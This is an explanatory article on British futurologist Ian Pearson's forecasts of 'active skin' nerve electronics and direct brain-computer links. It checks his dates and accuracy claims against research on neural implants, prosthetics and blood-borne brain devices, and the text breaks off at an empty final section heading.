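# Ian Pearson on merging humans and machines through active skin and brain links

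## Who Ian Pearson is and how he makes his forecasts

Ian Pearson is a British futurologist who forecasts technology and its effects on work and daily life. He did this for the telecommunications company BT from 1991 to 2007 and has since run Futurizon, a small futures consultancy. Some of his forecasts are about joining people to computers. He expects electronics on and in the skin to read and stimulate nerves, an idea he calls active skin, and later devices to connect the brain to machines. He argues that people will need that brain connection to keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI), and that nobody can safely build AI far more capable than people until that connection exists.

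### From missiles to futurology

Pearson came to forecasting through engineering. He graduated in applied mathematics and theoretical physics from Queen's University Belfast in 1981, according to the agency biography Speakers Den's *Ian Pearson*, and joined Shorts Missile Systems. Travolution's *Profile*, a trade-magazine interview from about 2005, describes his four years there, when his work ranged from mechanical engineering to simulating battlefield strategy. He joined BT Laboratories in 1985 as a performance analyst and worked on network design, cybernetics and mobile systems before BT made him its futurologist. Pearson counts the missile years as part-time futurology. He recalls in *The Future is 30 Years Away* (2010), a post on his blog Timeguide, that the systems he started on in 1981 did not enter use until the late 1990s.

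Journalists usually call Ian Pearson "Dr Pearson", but his doctorate is an honorary one from the University of Westminster, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ian D. Pearson*. The page also lists his books, including an atlas of the future and a guide to business in 2010, and describes his interest in placing electronics in the skin.

His biographies also credit him with more than 1,750 inventions in the Speakers Den text, more than 1,850 in Infobip's *What Will Mobile Messaging Look Like In 20 Years?* and over 1,900 in World Academy of Art and Science's *Pearson, Ian*. All of them name text messaging and the active contact lens, a lens with electronics in it. Both are best treated as Pearson's own claims. In KnowTechie's *Futurist says smartphones will be extinct by 2040. We’re calling B.S*, the journalist Matthew Hughes points to a 1991 document in which Pearson described sending text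 through landline phones. The telecoms industry had begun work on mobile text messaging in 1982, and the engineers Friedhelm Hillebrand and Bernard Ghillebaert had worked out its concept by 1984. Pearson may well have had a related idea, but he did not invent the service people use. The lens claim is harder to judge because the World Academy's entry gives neither a design nor a date. Commissariat (2011), in *Digital contact lenses come into focus*, credits an international team with the first working prototype of a lens that displays information.

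Since Pearson left BT, companies have often commissioned or publicised his forecasts. Live Science's *Contact Lenses to Double as TVs* covers one of them and a related report that the electrical retailer Comet paid for. Hughes received the prediction that smartphones will die out by 2040 from Back Market, which sells second-hand electronics. In such campaigns, Hughes says, a firm usually hires a spokesperson to make a provocative statement, emails it to a long list of journalists and hopes for attention and links. This doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it favours the boldest ones and strips out the reasoning, so Pearson's own posts and BT papers are better evidence of what he thinks than the headlines.

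### Nerves, brains and the devices that connect to them

A nerve cell signals with brief electrical pulses. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When something excites the cell enough, channels in its membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and the voltage flips for roughly a thousandth of a second. The flip triggers the same change in the next stretch of membrane, so the pulse travels along the fibre. Pulses in a given fibre are all about the same size, so a firm press on a fingertip differs from a light one in how often the fibres fire and how many fire at once.

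The peripheral nerves, those outside the brain and spinal cord, are bundles of nerve fibres, each with a fairly fixed job. One fibre carries touch from a particular patch of skin, and another carries commands to a particular muscle. An engineer who stimulates a touch fibre can expect the person to feel something at the place the fibre comes from. A memory or an intention, by contrast, is a pattern across large numbers of the brain's around 86 billion nerve cells, each connected to a great many others, so no single fibre carries it. Pearson forecasts both electronics that exchange signals with the skin's nerves and electronics that exchange thoughts with a brain, but the second would require far more than the first.

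A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, sends signals into the brain, or does both. Signals can be read from outside the skull. *The Future of the Mind* (2025), written for a conference panel of neuroscientists, lists functional MRI, PET and EEG as the main ways of observing a living brain at work. Together they track blood flow, metabolism and electrical activity. EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up the blurred sum of signals from very many cells. Electrodes in the brain tissue can pick out single cells, but implanting them requires surgery. In either case, software must then learn which patterns go with which intention. To send signals in, a device usually passes small currents through implanted electrodes, as surgeons already do to treat Parkinson's disease. Pearson's idea of a direct brain link goes much further, to a two-way connection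 with enough capacity to make the brain part of a computer system.

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind, including limits on intelligence and lifespan. Pearson's forecasts cover many of the same subjects. He and Tracey Follows wrote a book about putting biotechnology and computing into every cell of the body, and the Lifeboat Foundation's summary describes the technology's benefits and dangers as enormous. However, Pearson's BT forecasts came with a statement that their authors did not necessarily approve of what they predicted.

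### How he arrives at a date

Pearson (2000) describes his forecasting method in *Technology Timeline*, a paper for BT's technical journal. The forecaster starts from the rates at which many separate technologies are developing and works out what will be possible and roughly when. The forecaster then considers how those technologies will affect one another and society, and builds scenarios a company can plan with. Pearson adds that many things will turn out differently anyway. He told Travolution that his tools included trend analysis, common sense, knowing when to listen to other people and "a lot of thinking".

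Pearson compares forecasting to driving in fog. He told the magazine that a driver may misread a shape in the distance, but few would refuse to look out of the window. In the 2010 post, he says that visibility is excellent at ten years and ends at about thirty, although a few developments show through from further off, like bright lights. His examples are full links between brain and machine, conscious machines and electronic immortality.

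The method suits memory chips and optical fibres better than it suits brain links. Chips and fibres had decades of measured growth that a forecaster could extend to estimate a date. Brain links had no such record, and their date depends on surgery, materials and an understanding of how the brain codes information.

### A shared idea at BT

Others at BT shared Pearson's expectation that brains and computers would join. Forecasting there was a team activity, which Ward traces in *Computing the Long Range* to a planning department that operated from 1966 to 1981, when the telephone system was publicly owned, and used computer simulations to generate business plans. By the 1990s the best-known forecaster at BT's laboratories was Peter Cochrane, who, according to The Independent's *Virtually here*, had started with a Post Office apprenticeship and night school. In January 1995 Cochrane and Pearson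 published "200 futures for 2020" in a British engineering journal.

*The ultimate PC* (Connor, 1995), a newspaper article published on 28 May 1995, reported Cochrane's prediction that scientists would start to develop direct links between silicon chips and the brain by 2020, possibly by growing nerve cells on the chip. He also predicted that brains and computers might be connected within fifty years, and that a person could then carry a whole encyclopaedia in their head. Cochrane argued that the capacity of memory chips was growing so fast that a computer would hold as much as a person by 2015. That growth is a reason to expect chips with large memories, but it does not show when they could be connected to a brain, which is the hard part.

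A few years later, the forecast date was firmer and nearer. AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article from an American association for military communications, describes a calendar of forecasts kept by Cochrane's office, which gave 2030 for a full direct brain link and 2035 for an artificial human brain. The article places 2020 about twenty years ahead, so it dates from around 1999 or 2000. BT's "wired man" research programme at the time covered far more modest technology: better pacemakers, electronic pain relief, a unit connected to the brain to control epilepsy, and sensors in the body that would report to a ring or an armband.

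Because the lists were joint work, an entry is evidence of what Pearson's group thought, and only indirectly of his own views. His signed writing can differ from the lists. For example, the 2005 edition moved the full direct brain link up to the 2020s, while his 2010 post puts it no earlier than 2040.

### The BT Technology Timeline

The August 2005 edition, *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), is the fullest of these lists. Its fifteen pages contain hundreds of one-line forecasts under eighteen subject headings, from artificial intelligence to wearable technology. In his introduction, Ian Neild, a BT researcher, lists the sources as the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and conversations with experts. The 2005 edition repeats some earlier forecasts, including a moon base the size of a small village and global environmental management corporations, which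 both appear in the calendar that AFCEA described.

Entries due before 2020 fall into one of five date bands: 2006–2010, 2008–2012, 2011–2015, 2013–2017 or 2016–2020. The bands overlap, so 2012, for example, falls in two of them. Later entries are dated only by decade, from the 2020s to the 2050s. An addendum of "wild cards" gives the earliest dates for events that could happen at almost any time, including an asteroid strike, contact with aliens and the invention of time travel (2075).

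"We are just saying they are possible," Neild wrote in the introduction, a caveat that applies to every entry. He invited readers to ask whether each one was likely, too early, too late or ludicrous. Companies used the list to start workshops. In *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), the announcement of the new edition, Neild described the timeline's purpose as helping organisations design products with future customers in mind. On that reading, an entry is a prompt for discussion, and nobody is proved wrong if the event doesn't happen.

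### The claim to be right 85% of the time

Pearson presents his forecasts as likely, not just possible. In *The Future is 30 Years Away*, he writes that an experienced forecaster looking ten years ahead can get "85-90% of it about right", at least in areas driven by basic technological progress, but he offers no tally to support this figure.

To test the figure, someone would need a list of dated forecasts, fixed in advance so that nobody could drop the failures, and a rule for what counts as right, agreed before anyone looked at the results. The 2005 timeline supplies the list and the dates but no rule. It also lists a war over water twice, under 2006–2010 and 2008–2012. The "active contact lens" is dated 2011–2015, and Commissariat reported a prototype in November 2011. That forecast was right if a laboratory device is enough, but wrong if the entry meant something people could buy.

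Revisions also make the forecasts harder to score. Cerillion's *Back to the Future* (2025), a software company's look back at the 1995 list, notes that Cochrane and Pearson expected virtual reality in living rooms by 1999, when home virtual reality barely existed. The 2005 edition has a very similar entry for 2011–2015, so a scorer who used only the latest edition would not see the first miss. Cerillion also found successes, such as a computer faster than ten trillion operations per second, which the two men expected in 2004 and IBM unveiled in 2001. But the company picked a handful of entries out of 200, so its article can't be used to calculate an overall success rate.

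Two of Neild and Pearson's 2005 forecasts differ widely in accuracy. They gave 2008–2012 for a world population of 7 billion, and the United Nations marked that milestone on 31 October 2011. The forecast was right but easy, because there were about 6.5 billion people in 2005 and the timeline itself gives a growth rate of 1.3% a year. At that rate, the population would reach 7.0 billion in 2011 (6.5 × 1.013⁶). They also expected androids, robots in human form, to make up 10% of the population by 2016–2020, or roughly 800 million androids. In 2020 humanoid robots were still research machines and showpieces, so the forecast was wrong by several orders of magnitude. Two entries out of hundreds are too few to score the timeline, but they suggest that a fair scoring rule would give less credit for extending a steady trend than for predicting something that few people expected.

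A futurist's accuracy score can depend more on the scoring rule than on the forecasts. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil claims 86% for his predictions from the 1990s, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Dan Luu, a programmer who graded futurists' predictions independently, gave Kurzweil 7%. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, on the futurist Andy Hines's blog, reports a self-assessment of 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. Pearson's "about right" sounds like the looser standard, which includes "essentially correct" forecasts, and his 85–90% is close to what other futurists give themselves under it. Outside judges have given lower scores over longer spans. The blog Cold Takes discusses a scoring of science fiction writers' forecasts, most of them for thirty or more years ahead. It reports that about half of Isaac Asimov's were right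 and nearer 35% of Robert Heinlein's, but concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good result.

Even if Pearson's figure is correct, it applies to forecasts ten years out. His 2010 post treats robots, AI and brain-machine links separately, as fields where imagination has run far ahead of engineering, and he expected brain links to become common only in the 2050s or 2060s. The figure therefore does not support his dates for brain links. The 2005 timeline, however, predicted active skin for 2008–2012, well within the range at which he considers visibility excellent.

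## Active skin: electronics that read and stimulate nerves

Pearson's active skin would connect a person's nerves to a computer, so the person could record a sensation, feel it again later or pass it to someone else.

### A business card sent through a handshake

Pearson traces the idea to an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Vice's *Ctrl+Alt+Orgasm*, he recalls that MIT researchers showed at the end of the 1990s that a handshake could transmit the information on a business card. Reading about it made him wonder about using the skin to transmit electricity. The work is a few years older than he remembers. Zimmerman (1995) described the system and the handshake demonstration in *Personal Area Networks (PAN)*, a master's thesis at the MIT Media Lab.

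The research began when Zimmerman's supervisor, Neil Gershenfeld, wanted to track the position of Yo-Yo Ma's cello bow without interfering with his playing. The group sent a weak signal from an antenna on the cello and measured its strength at the bow. They noticed that a hand in the electric field greatly weakened the signal. Another group at the laboratory needed a way to connect the gadgets people carry, and Gershenfeld and Zimmerman realised they could send data through the body by varying the field.

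*Article on Personal Area Networks* (Abowd, 1997) reproduces Zimmerman's journal article explaining the demonstration. Two people each had a device the size of a thick credit card near their feet. One device applied a rapidly alternating voltage to the first person's body, switching it on for a 1 and off for a 0. When the two shook hands, a current of about 50 trillionths of an ampere passed through both bodies to the second device and returned through the ground. The data travelled at 2,400 bits per second, and a computer then displayed the business card.

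Zimmerman called the body a "wet wire". The experiment showed that a body can conduct a signal from one machine to another without involving the nerves, which is much easier than reading a nerve's signal or making the nerve carry a different one. Pearson took a question from the MIT work, but his answer required different technology.

### From a vibrating membrane to capsules in the skin

Pearson described active skin in stages at a London panel on sex robots, transcribed in Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines* (2015). He said the technology was about fifteen years old, dating it to around 2000. The first stage is a membrane that sticks to the skin's surface. It would contain polymer gels that contract under an electric current, so a computer could make the membrane vibrate. The second stage puts devices into the skin and links them to the nervous system, and later stages reach the brain.

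In Maxim's *Meet the Man Who Sees Networked Brains, Virtual Immortality, and Endless Orgasms*, Pearson imagines the second-stage devices as electronic capsules about the size of skin cells, planted in the skin so that they connect to nerves. TechRadar's *5 intriguing future AV technologies* describes a version for gamers, who would visit a clinic on a Saturday morning to have active skin printed on their fingertips.

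These interviews give only an outline, but most of the steps follow from how nerves work. To record a touch, a capsule would have to sit close enough to a nerve fibre to detect the small voltage change as each pulse passes. Because a fibre's pulses hardly vary in size, a computer would mainly need to store when each one came and which fibre carried it. To replay the touch, the capsule would send a small current into the tissue to make the same fibre fire with the same timing. If the capsules covered enough fibres, the brain would receive something close to the original pattern.

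Sending the recording to another person is harder because no two people have the same arrangement of nerve fibres, and their capsules would not land in the same places. Software would need to identify which of the second person's fibres serve the same patch of skin and respond to the same kind of touch, perhaps by stimulating them one at a time while the person reports what they feel.

A detailed recording would also contain a lot of data. If a patch of skin 10 centimetres square had 250 sensors per square centimetre, roughly fingertip density, and each sensor produced one byte 500 times a second, the patch would produce 100 million bits per second (25,000 × 500 × 8). Zimmerman calculated that the handshake channel could carry at most 417,000 bits per second, using the formula C = B log(1 + S/N), with a bandwidth B of 400,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio S/N of 10. He seems to have used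 a base-10 logarithm, but the formula gives bits only with base 2. Base 2 raises the limit to about 1.4 million bits per second, and the patch would still need about 70 times that. Other wireless links are fast enough, so the amount of data does not rule out active skin, but tiny capsules would need power to send it.

The capsules would have to go below the outer layer of skin, which constantly wears away. National Geographic's *Hair-thin ‘electronic skin’ monitors hearts and brains, controls video games* (2011) describes a real stick-on patch with this problem. Its developers expected each patch to last perhaps a week, because skin sheds over about two weeks. The wearer could easily apply a new one, but replacing thousands of capsules would mean another visit to the clinic.

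### Uses, and a warning about hackers

Some of the uses Pearson gives need only a display, not a connection to nerves. In Silicon Republic's *Visions of a Stepford society* (2006), he described video tattoos, a virtual keyboard on the forearm, and make-up containing tiny computer particles that would show video on the body. The 2005 BT timeline lists similar products, including a touch-sensitive display on the forearm and a printer that puts buttons on the skin.

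In a forecast made with the mobile phone company O2, Pearson predicted that sensors below the skin would track a person's health, suggest when to exercise, alert medical staff to a risk and call an ambulance in an emergency. Tiny capsules close to nerve endings would let people feel a handshake or a hug from someone far away. Pearson expected this to make phone and computer conversations feel closer.

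Pearson also proposes sexual uses for active skin. He told Vice that people could record a sexual experience and replay it, download someone else's, or let a partner trigger an orgasm over a network. He imagined clothing or attachments with their own senses that would let people feel as though they had a different body and change gender by changing outfit. These uses would need a neural implant as well as electronics in the skin.

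Pearson saw early on that other people might take control of such devices. In December 2004 he said in *When technology gets personal* (Twist, 2004) that wearers of smart make-up would not want "people hacking in and writing messages on your forehead". He called for security to be part of the design, since electronics in such close contact with the body would also collect private information. The danger is greater if a device can stimulate nerves, because an intruder might then cause pain. Eleven years later, when the chair of the Virtual Futures panel asked who would own a record of someone's sexual experience, Pearson said he didn't know and that it depended on how people built the system. He thought a teenager might write the software and put it into wide use before anyone debated a law.

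The public seemed less keen on sharing feelings than Pearson was. O2 published survey results with the forecast, and Wareable reports that the respondents were UK adults. According to O2, 56% would consider implants for practical purposes. Monitoring health appealed to 41% and unlocking doors to 23%. Sharing feelings, the use closest to Pearson's main idea, was the least popular at 10%. O2's announcement doesn't give a sample size or name a polling firm, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

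O2 was also promoting false nails and jewellery that together formed a phone, which it had developed with the inventor Sean Miles and the beauty brand Nails Inc. The wearer used the phone by raising a finger to the face. Shoppers could try the nails for a week at Harvey Nichols in London, according to Bdaily's *O2 and Nails Inc unveil new wearable tech that could replace smartphones* (2017). The nails were removable and much closer to a small headset than to active skin.

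### Dates that disagree

Pearson's dates for active skin span about forty years. Two of the most important interviews, in Vice and Maxim, are undated. The Vice article probably appeared in late 2015, because its reporter had recently met Pearson at the sex robot panel on 3 November that year. Maxim describes Pearson as having spent 25 years on future technology, which suggests 2016 if the count starts with his BT job in 1991. Bdaily's report dates the O2 announcement to 19 December 2017.

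| Date of forecast | Source | What it covers | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Neild and Pearson | Active skin | 2008–2012 |
| August 2005 | Neild and Pearson | Sensors that stimulate nerves directly | 2011–2015 |
| August 2005 | Neild and Pearson | Recording of experiences | 2030s |
| Late 2015 | Vice | Active skin with a neural implant | 2040s and 2050s |
| About 2016 | Maxim | Capsules in the skin that record and replay sensations | Nearer 2020 than 2050 |
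| December 2017 | O2 | Sensors near nerve endings for remote touch | 2049 |
| Undated | TechRadar | Active skin on gamers' fingertips | 2025 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the name "active skin", which covers everything from a vibrating sticker to a connection with the nervous system. It makes sense to expect the sticker first. Neild and Pearson seem to have had a similar order in mind, since they put active skin in 2008–2012, direct nerve stimulation a few years later and full recording of experiences in the 2030s. But their list is inconsistent. It puts "orgasm by email" in 2011–2015, long before experience recording, and dates video tattoos to 2006–2010 under one heading and 2008–2012 under another.

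The Vice and Maxim dates are harder to reconcile. Both articles describe people recording sensations through their nerves and replaying them, and Pearson probably gave the two interviews within months of each other. The neural implant in the Vice version could explain a later date, but hardly a gap of twenty years or more. O2's 2049 is weaker evidence of what he thought, because the company used that year for the whole report, including visors and virtual meetings, and probably made no separate estimate for skin sensors.

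Pearson's earliest forecast date is the easiest to judge. If active skin means thin electronics that stick to the body, the device National Geographic covered in 2011 arrived on time. If it means a nerve link that can record and replay sensations, he was wrong, since Vice called active skin "just a concept for now" three years after the forecast period ended.

### Why vibration is easier than writing to a nerve

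Engineers at UC San Diego built a simple system for recording and replaying touch, described in *After Touch Screens, Researchers Demonstrate Electronic Recording and Replay of Human Touch* (2013). A computer connected an 8 × 8 grid of transparent pressure sensors to an 8 × 8 grid of small polymer diaphragms. When someone pressed the sensors, the computer stored the pattern, and the diaphragms later moved to reproduce it. The engineers set the force and movement by changing the voltage and charging time, and they could edit a recording before playing it. Doctors who cared for newborns had asked for a way to record a mother holding her premature baby and replay her touch in an incubator.

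This is quite close to the first stage of Pearson's design, with polymers that move under electronic control. However, it has 64 points, compared with 25,000 for the patch in the earlier example, and it measures pressure on a surface but doesn't read nerves. The researchers also expected to need human trials to learn which movements felt like which pressures.

Electronic skin for machines has since gained more and faster sensors. The NESS's *Electronic Skin* (2019) quotes a paper on arrays of up to 240 artificial touch receptors, each of which sends a signal as soon as it detects something new, rather than in turn. The signals arrive after a constant delay of one millisecond. This could reduce the data a large patch produces, because receptors that detect nothing new don't have to send anything. However, the system gives a machine a sense of touch, and making a person feel something is a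 separate task.

Vibration is the easiest way to do that because the skin's own receptors turn movement into nerve pulses. When a diaphragm pushes on a fingertip and bends the skin, many fibres respond, each in its usual way, and the brain gets a familiar kind of pattern. The engineer doesn't need to know which fibres are involved or what code they use. The device can also sit a millimetre out of place and still feel much the same, and it works on another person without a map of their nerves.

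An electrode that stimulates nerves directly bypasses those receptors. Its current spreads through the tissue and excites the fibres that respond most easily, usually the thicker ones, even when the target is a thin fibre beside them. The excited fibres tend to fire together, which rarely happens in natural touch, so people often feel tingling or buzzing. To reproduce the feel of a material such as wool, a device would have to stimulate particular fibres without exciting their neighbours and time each fibre's signals separately.

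However, vibration can reproduce only part of what people feel. Deli Wang, a senior researcher on the San Diego project, pointed out that touch includes pressure, temperature, texture, moisture, pain and itching. A membrane can press and vibrate, but a convincing hug would also need warmth, which a heater could add. The sexual experiences Pearson describes would need even more, so he has a good reason to want direct access to the nerves.

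Surgeons can already provide such access, but with hardware much larger than a capsule. In 2002 the British cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick had a device implanted in his arm that exchanged signals with his nerves in both directions. The Open University reports that he used it to control an electric wheelchair and an artificial hand. In a later experiment, his wife had electrodes in the nerves of her arm, and when she closed her hand, Warwick received a pulse of current. He called this "a very basic telegraphic form of communication". The pulse was a real signal between two nervous systems, three years before the BT timeline predicted active skin, but it carried far less than the feeling of her hand closing.

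### How much smaller the capsules would have to be

A skin cell is about 30 micrometres across. In 2025 engineers at Cornell University reported one of the smallest wireless neural implants so far, at about 300 by 70 micrometres. It is powered by light and also uses light to transmit the signals it records. It is about ten times as long as a skin cell and covers about 23 times the area of a square capsule 30 micrometres on each side. It also only reads signals, while Pearson's capsules would have to stimulate nerves too.

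Shrinking the implant to the size of a cell would reduce its power. Under the same light, a capsule with 1/23 of the area would collect about 1/23 of the energy. A brighter light could make up some of the loss, but it would also heat the skin. Batteries lose capacity even faster as they shrink, because the energy they store depends on volume. A battery a tenth as long, wide and thick holds about a thousandth as much energy.

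The signal would also get worse. If the recording electrode shrank in proportion, its electrical resistance would rise about 23-fold. Random thermal noise grows with the square root of resistance, so it would be nearly five times as strong (√23 ≈ 4.8), while the nerve pulse would be no larger. Shrinking the electrode would also limit stimulation, because an electrode can safely deliver only a certain amount of charge per unit of surface area.

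Ordinary radio would be a poor way to get the data out. An efficient antenna is usually about half a wavelength long, so a 30-micrometre antenna would need a frequency of about 5 trillion hertz, which the water in skin absorbs strongly. This is one reason to use light, as the Cornell engineers did.

Pearson's choice of the skin helps with some of this. A capsule beside a nerve fibre would pick up a stronger signal and need less current to make the fibre fire. Light would also reach it more easily than it reaches a brain implant, because the capsule would lie close to the surface. A membrane on top of the skin could supply the light and collect the data. A workable active skin might therefore need both of his stages at once, with capsules that stay in place for years beneath a membrane that the wearer replaces every week or so.

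## Direct brain links, mind backups and enhanced people

Capsules in the skin would reach only the peripheral nerves, so Pearson proposes a direct brain link to connect thought itself to a computer. In his 2016 interview with Maxim, he said that tiny injected particles would travel through the blood into the brain and attach to neurons (nerve cells). They would pick up electrical signals and send them to computers outside. He ruled out "opening up your head and sticking a chip in it".

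In 2005, Neild and Pearson had spread related forecasts over several decades. They expected thought recognition to be an everyday form of computer input by 2016–2020. Electronic brain implants, a full direct brain link and "network based telepathy" would follow in the 2020s. In the 2030s people would have brain "add-ons", and an interface to a smart computer would replace learning. Brain implants were a safe forecast, since implants for Parkinson's disease already existed. They were wrong about thought recognition, as almost everyone in 2020 still used a keyboard, a touchscreen or their voice.

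### What the particles would have to do

The blood–brain barrier is the lining of the brain's blood vessels. Its cells fit together so tightly that most large molecules and particles stay in the blood. Oxygen still gets through easily, but glucose needs a special transporter.

Particles that crossed it would then have to settle beside useful neurons and stay there. Each would need enough power to detect a neuron's pulses, and its data would have to reach a receiver outside the skull. Pearson describes the particles only as sending signals out. But he also told Maxim that people would think of a question and get the answer over a network, which would require the particles to write to neurons as well as read them.

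### Electronics that travel in the blood

The closest real technology comes from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT. In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe discs 10 micrometres wide and about 200 nanometres thick. Each disc is a solar cell that turns light into a current. The researchers bonded the discs to monocytes, immune cells that travel to inflamed tissue and can cross the blood–brain barrier.

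The team tested the discs in mice by inflaming a small region deep in the brain, then injecting about 2 million cell–disc hybrids into the blood. Three days later, about 14,000 discs had lodged in the brain. Almost none got there when the team injected discs without cells, or when the mice had no inflammation.

The researchers then powered the discs with pulses of near-infrared light for 20 minutes and counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. They found about 318 per square millimetre, compared with 73 to 108 in mice that lacked the discs, the light or both. In a separate test with recording electrodes, 14 of 64 units fired more when the light came on.

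The discs can stimulate neurons but can't read their activity, which Yadav and colleagues leave to future work. The Cornell implant can do this, but it is far too big for the brain's finest blood vessels, which are less than 10 micrometres wide.

A disc this small would have difficulty reading a neuron's signals. A firing neuron changes the voltage in the fluid beside it by perhaps 100 millionths of a volt, and the change fades over roughly a tenth of a millimetre. Two contacts on opposite edges of a 10-micrometre disc would differ by only about 10 millionths of a volt, which noise could easily hide. The disc would also have very little power to amplify the signal. A disc produced roughly half a billionth of a watt through a whole mouse brain and skull, about 6.5 millimetres in all. If it reported every millisecond whether its neuron had fired, it would have half a trillionth of a joule for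 each bit, while a Bluetooth chip uses thousands of times more.

The total amount of data depends on how many neurons the link covers. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, a million neurons would produce a billion bits per second, which a fast wireless link can carry. All 86 billion neurons in the brain would produce 86 trillion bits per second. The computer would also have to work out which neuron each particle had settled beside, because nobody chooses where a particle in the blood settles.

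Delivery would also need to improve. Only about 0.7% of the injected discs reached the mouse brains. At that rate, putting one disc beside every human neuron would take about 12 trillion hybrids (86 billion ÷ 0.007). Monocytes are about 15 micrometres across, so that many hybrids would take up about 22 litres, while an adult has about 5 litres of blood. A useful link might need far fewer discs, and doctors could divide them into several doses, but Pearson's single injection looks implausible with this method.

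A healthy customer would also have no inflamed region to attract the cells. According to MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery*, the researchers hope to reach other parts of the brain with other cell types and to start clinical trials for treating disease within three years. They have yet to show that discs delivered through the blood stay in place for long. Discs placed directly in the brain were still there after six months, but the fluorescent signal from the injected hybrids returned to its starting level within ten days.

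### The surgical route

Brain–computer interfaces have advanced much further through surgical implants, the method Pearson rejected. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software turns the signals from the electrodes into commands for a computer.

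Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had more than 30 participants by late November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the stage meant to produce the evidence needed to sell a device. The trial will recruit people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

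Other groups place their electrodes differently.

| System | Position of electrodes | Number of electrodes | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Threads in the brain | 1,024 | More than 30 | Over 10 bits per second; typing at 40 words per minute |
| BrainGate speech implant | In the brain | 256 | One man with ALS | Talking for twelve hours at a stretch |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the brain | 421 | Trial began in 2026 | Real-time speech by the first participant |
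| Precision Neuroscience | Film on the brain's surface | 1,024 | Dozens, for short periods | FDA clearance for up to 30 days' use |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel beside the brain's movement area | 16 | Ten in early trials | Simple commands, such as clicks |

The figures for Neuralink's speeds come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which summarises Neuralink's own update. Ten bits per second is equivalent to picking one of 1,024 options every second. People using a mouse by hand manage 8 to 10 bits per second, so the fastest participants have matched or slightly passed them. Neuralink next aims for 140 words per minute, about the speed of conversation.

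The speech results matter more to people who have lost their voice. Casey Harrell, the man with the BrainGate implant, can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). In 2024 his research team reported 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The first person to use the Paradromics device chose her own words and spoke to her grandchildren on the phone.

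In *Think Fast*, Paradromics also advertises a much higher speed for its device, more than 200 bits per second. In that test, software identified sounds that sheep were hearing. The result shows how much information the electrodes can pick up, but a person can't necessarily produce deliberate commands that fast.

All these systems mainly detect attempts to move or speak, and the brain areas that organise those are fairly well known. They give people back something close to the speed of a hand or a voice. Pearson's link would have to detect a question the user had not tried to say, and it is much less clear where in the brain to look for that.

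Writing to the brain is further behind. In a stroke patient, an implant from the German company CorTec stimulated the brain to help recovery and let the patient control a computer. CorTec's chief executive told Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that he knew of no earlier case of one implant doing both. Schuettler (2020), in *Abstracts from the Fourth Bioelectronic Medicine Summit*, describes the hardware, which has 32 contacts and is powered wirelessly by a unit outside the body. The link is two-way, but the incoming pulses adjust brain activity and carry no message. Neuralink has designed a stimulation chip with 1,680 channels for its planned vision implant, according to the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports, while a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres.

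Surgery also limits who would want a link. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviews reports of wound problems, neurological complications and changes in the devices, and finds the studies too small and too different to compare well. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy person who wants faster web searches has much less to gain. Pearson was therefore right that a link for everyone would have to avoid open surgery.

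Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes another approach, in which neurons grown outside the body would be laid on the brain's surface and grow into it. Electrodes or a camera would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals to them. In 1995, Cochrane made the similar suggestion of growing nerve cells on a chip. The patent doesn't show that the design works in people, and the implant would still require an operation.

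### Better bodies and shared thoughts

Pearson expects people to improve their bodies as well as their minds. He has forecast artificial limbs better than natural ones and said that 98% of the body would be replaceable by 2025. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight, so he may have meant everything except the brain. If so, he was wrong. Surgeons can replace hips, knees and heart valves with artificial parts, but nobody has a permanent artificial liver.

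Prosthetic limbs have improved more slowly than Pearson hoped. Young (2023), a scientist who has lost an arm and a leg, calls commercial prostheses useful but "nowhere near the organic limbs they seek to replace". A natural leg can run, jump, kick and balance, while an artificial one usually does only a few of these things well. Connecting a prosthesis directly to the body helps. A report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes a bionic knee, integrated with the user's own tissue, that let amputees walk faster and climb stairs more easily. Two users said it felt more like part of their own body. AI also helps because it is good at finding patterns in noisy nerve signals (NeuroLogica Blog, 2026). These advances improve on older prostheses, but a limb that outperforms a healthy leg at everything is still a forecast.

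In *The Future*, an undated essay from his BT years, Pearson predicts that people with a two-way brain link would use outside computers to extend their own thinking. They would share thoughts with machines and with one another, and have "a group existence" alongside their individual one. He calls them *Homo cyberneticus* and expects them to move so far ahead of everyone else that they would in effect start a new species. Those who also changed their genes would be *Homo hybridus*. Once most of a person's mind was in the machine, they would no longer need a body and would become *Homo machinus*.

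A group existence would require software that translated between brains. Two people thinking of the same dog don't use matching sets of neurons, so sending one person's pattern into the other's brain would probably produce nonsense. Words already solve this problem because each listener turns them into their own pattern. A link that sent words silently would be useful, and decoding speech is a step towards it. But such a link would be more like a phone call than a shared mind.

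### From a link to a backup

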